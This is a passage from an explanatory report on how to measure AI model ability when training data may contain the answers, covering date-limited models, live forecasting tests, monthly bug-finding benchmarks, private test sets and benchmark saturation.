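Much of the work since then has come from finance, where researchers call this kind of leakage lookahead bias. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a family of twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. Its developers also drew each model's instruction-tuning examples from documents of the same year, because ordinary examples would bring in later knowledge. To check the cutoffs, they measured how well each model predicted text about different years.

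Because the models differ mainly in their training cutoffs, researchers can compare forecasts from the same headlines using one model whose training data covers the outcome and one whose data does not. On 61,000 sets of headlines, each about one company on one day, forecasts without later information achieved a very high annualised Sharpe ratio (return relative to its volatility) of 3.20. Models whose training data covered the outcomes added a premium of 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) per standard deviation. Leakage therefore had a clear effect, but the forecasts also performed well without it.

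*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), by He, Lv, Manela and Wu, also forecasts stock returns from news and finds the bias relatively modest. It notes that the bias's size depends on the model and the use, so this result doesn't show that the bias would be modest in bug-finding.

*NoLBERT* (2025) limits the training text at both ends, to the years from 1976 to 1995. Its developers excluded older text because words change meaning over time, a reason unrelated to leakage. In the early 1900s, for example, "running a program" meant organising an event.

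### Historical models and misdated text

Other researchers have chosen much earlier cutoffs. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, almost all from books in Harvard's library.

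Text catalogued as old can contain newer information, because a scanned book may have a modern introduction, a library stamp or the wrong catalogue date. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with a classifier that looked for anachronistic phrases, while Luo and colleagues used rules to remove stamps, web addresses and publishers' details. In the examples that taught their model to answer questions, Luo and colleagues accepted an answer only if its words came from the historical source passage or a short list of function words. Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge answers, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in modern-style lists after this training.

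Both teams then found that the model predicted descriptions of events after the cutoff less well than descriptions of earlier ones. A modern model that Luo and colleagues tested for comparison showed no such drop. But an average over many events can hide a few leaked facts, so Luo and colleagues also questioned several models on 1,744 individual events. They scored the answers by a strict rule, which required the right year and some correct information that was not in the question, and by a lenient rule, which ignored the year.

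| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled (strict / lenient) | Later events recalled (strict / lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |

The last column understates leakage. TypewriterLM recalled only 6.2% of the events its training data should have covered, so it would probably fail to recall most leaked events too. Under the strict rule, talkie scored 0.0%, although Levine and colleagues had found that it had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. That finding contradicts their description of such models as "contamination-free by construction".

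Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way the library dates journals and other series. The main date can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass the filter if its journal had started before 1913. Developers of date-limited models should date each volume separately, then search the finished collection for names and events that nobody could have written about before the cutoff.

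### Rediscovering general relativity

Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence.

The dating error that Luo and colleagues found would invalidate this test. *Annalen der Physik* was founded in the eighteenth century and published Einstein's full account of general relativity in 1916. A filter that dated articles by when their journal began would let that paper, and so the answer, into the training data.

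The test also involves hindsight, because the evaluator knows that there was a theory to find and roughly where to look. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes how Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on data from before 1900. Hla gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about an elevator that helped lead to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed. Einstein's insight about falling and gravity dates from 1907, after the model's cutoff, so even a success on relativity would have been partly due to Hla's elevator hint.

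Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose that an expert committee choose a past breakthrough that the system has not seen and give the system all the knowledge that preceded it. This is fairer than announcing the problem in advance, since developers cannot prepare for it. It would also allow the committee to set more than one problem, which a general claim about scientific ability requires.

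Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that current language models would fail because they could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not arrive at the assumptions themselves, as there were too few observations to generalise from. The argument is based on how the models learn, and nobody has tested it with a strong model and clean data. The failures of Hla's model do not settle the question, since a small model trained on old text might fail for many other reasons.

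### What a weaker model can tell us

The same difficulty affects every use of date-limited models. Levine and colleagues measured it by training a "modern twin" of talkie on recent web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge. They suspect that poor scans and differences in subject matter explain much of the rest. In their experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

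Modern tests also understate these models' ability somewhat. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday reasoning in the prose of around 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Qwen3-4B still scored 14 points higher, although it is the smaller model.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents its models' results as a "conservative lower bound" on forecast accuracy. This is sensible because if a weak model without later information forecasts well, the clues must have been available at the time, and a stronger model could presumably have used them too. We learn little from a poor forecast, since the model's weakness could explain it.

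An evaluator also can't measure a frontier model's leakage by subtracting a date-limited model's score from its score. If a date-limited model finds 5 of 100 old bugs and a frontier model finds 60, the difference of 55 may be due to skill, memory or both. A statistical adjustment could use the date-limited model as a leakage-free control, but such a large difference in ability makes it a poor match. New cases are better evidence about a particular frontier model.

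### Forecasts made before the outcome

Some new cases come from mathematics. 张 reports that in May 2026 an AI system disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made about 80 years earlier. Nobody had known the answer, so the system could not have remembered it, even without a limit on its training data. The solution did draw on ideas already in the literature.

A live forecasting test applies this principle to many questions at once. ForecastBench, which supplied the clean control for GPT-5.5, records forecasts of events that have not happened yet and scores them as the outcomes become known. Its creators, Karger, Bastani and colleagues, reported in 2024 that expert human forecasters were significantly more accurate than the best model. Companies have since replaced those models, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

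A live test removes several problems besides contamination. The systems can search the whole web without a date filter, since no page contains the outcome. The evaluator also chooses the questions without knowing the answers, but must still score every question whose deadline has passed, not only those that resolved early. The main drawback is that a test of one-year forecasts takes a year, and by then the model's developer may have withdrawn it.

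An evaluator who does not want to publish the forecasts at once can seal them:

1. Put every forecast in one file, with the exact model version, the scoring rule and a long random string.
2. Compute the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. Publish the hash where someone else records the date.
4. Publish the file after the outcomes are known, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

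The random string prevents readers from guessing the forecasts. Without it, someone could compute the hashes for "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Sealing does not prevent a dishonest evaluator from preparing several files and revealing only the best. For ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 files would cover every possible set of answers, so one would be entirely correct. The evaluator should therefore announce the number of files beforehand and open all of them afterward.

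### Fresh bugs every month

Tests of bug-finding can use a steady supply of newly disclosed flaws. *N-Day-Bench*, by the developer mufeedvh, is named for "N-days", flaws that are already public. Each month it takes new cases from GitHub's security advisories and gives a model the code as it stood just before the fix. The model has 24 commands to explore the code and write a report. One AI agent writes the answer key from the advisory, and another judges the report without being told which model wrote it. The benchmark has tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and publishes the full record of every run.

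The monthly refresh keeps the test recent, but the evaluator must still date each case by its earliest public trace and block the model's access to the web and the project's later history. This is still a retrospective benchmark, though with a much shorter delay, because the answers are already public when the model runs.

The test gives models hints about the sink, the place in the code where dangerous input ends up, so its scores measure how well the models trace a known kind of problem to its cause. It includes only projects with at least 10,000 stars on GitHub, which models are likely to know best.

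A monthly set is also small, so with 50 independent bugs and a success rate near one half, the 95% confidence interval is about 14 percentage points either way. Combining a year's bugs would narrow it to about 4 points, but this works only for models released before the first of those bugs became public. Scores from different months cannot be compared, so the evaluator has to run old and new models on the same month's bugs.

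### New discoveries and failed searches

When maintainers confirm a new flaw and credit an AI system with finding it, they establish that the flaw is real and that the system, possibly with human help, reported it first. The system is unlikely to have recalled the flaw from its training data, though someone should check for an old bug report that nobody acted on. The confirmation is strong evidence that the system can find flaws of that kind. One confirmed discovery refutes the claim that a system can only repeat what it has read.

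But a list of discoveries does not give a success rate. Suppose two companies each announce 12 new flaws. One company searched 15 projects and the other searched 1,500. The lists look the same, although a customer who asked each company to examine one project should expect very different results. To calculate a rate, readers need the searches that found nothing as well:

- every project searched, with the number of runs and the cost
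- every report the system made, including those that people rejected
- the time people spent choosing targets and checking reports

The scan of curl in which Claude Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw is useful because it shows how the model performed on a project that someone chose for reasons other than the model's success there.

Even a complete log does not show what share of the flaws a system found, because nobody knows how many there were. To estimate that share, testers can copy bugs from other codebases into the code being searched and count how many the system finds. They can also wait to see which flaws other people discover in the same code. This second method understates the system's performance if its reports lead to quick repairs, because other people will then mostly find the flaws it missed.

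### Private test sets and saturation

Evaluators who cannot wait for future outcomes often keep a test set private. This prevents developers from training on the questions, but it does not hide the outcomes. A model trained on news coverage of the 2025 elections can easily answer a secret question about the results, and the patches for old CVEs are public even if the test's list of CVEs is secret. Keeping the test set private prevents contamination only if the answers are also private, as with flaws in a company's unpublished code.

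Private test sets also become less reliable with use. Running a test through a company's API sends that company the questions. If an evaluator repeatedly reports scores to developers, the developers can keep the model versions that happen to score well, even if they never see a question.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the best models, in 60 text benchmarks. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of them, and they found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks. This is weak evidence that privacy is useless, because only 4 of the 60 were private and the study could have detected only a very large difference.

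The measure has limits as well. It divides the gap between the best and the fifth-best score by the gap's standard error, and calls the result *R*. The saturation index is then:

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

An index near 1 means that the top five are too close to separate. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error with the square root of the number of test items, instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For scores of 92% and 90% on 1,000 items, this gives an index of 0.93, or "very high". Using the full 1,000 would give 0.09, or "low".

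Akhtar and colleagues tried this change on their data. The order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category, out of five. Their finding that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated is therefore less reliable than their comparisons between benchmarks. They also found less saturation in benchmarks with more items, but this follows partly from the formula, because more items mean a smaller standard error.

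Saturation and contamination are different problems. If five models all solve 98% of a set of problems written last week, the test is saturated even though no model has seen the answers. Contamination can even delay saturation by raising the score of the model that has memorized the most answers above the others. Harder tasks, or more of them, can fix a saturated test, but fixing a contaminated one requires tasks whose answers the model has not seen. The study did not measure whether keeping answers private reduces contamination, so it gives no reason to stop keeping them private.

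### Choosing a method

The choice depends on how harmful an error would be, how long the decision can wait and how many new cases arrive. The necessary wait is the number of cases needed divided by the number that arrive each month. Measuring a success rate near one half to within 10 percentage points either way takes about 96 independent cases, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 384. If 30 usable bugs appear each month, the evaluator would need a little over three months to collect 96 cases and almost 13 months to collect 384.

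| Cost of an error | New cases | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any number | Use the existing "after" tasks and report the interval |
| High | Enough before the decision is due | Wait, and decide on the new cases |
| High | Enough, but too late | Use private cases now, decide cautiously, and start a live test |
| High | Too few at any time | Use private cases, and a date-limited model if a lower bound would help |

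The cautious assumption depends on the decision. A company deciding this week whether to release a model that may be able to attack software should assume that the model's high score on old bugs reflects real ability. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a forecasting model should assume that much of the model's high score on past events came from memorized training data. Both can revise their decisions once the live test has enough results.
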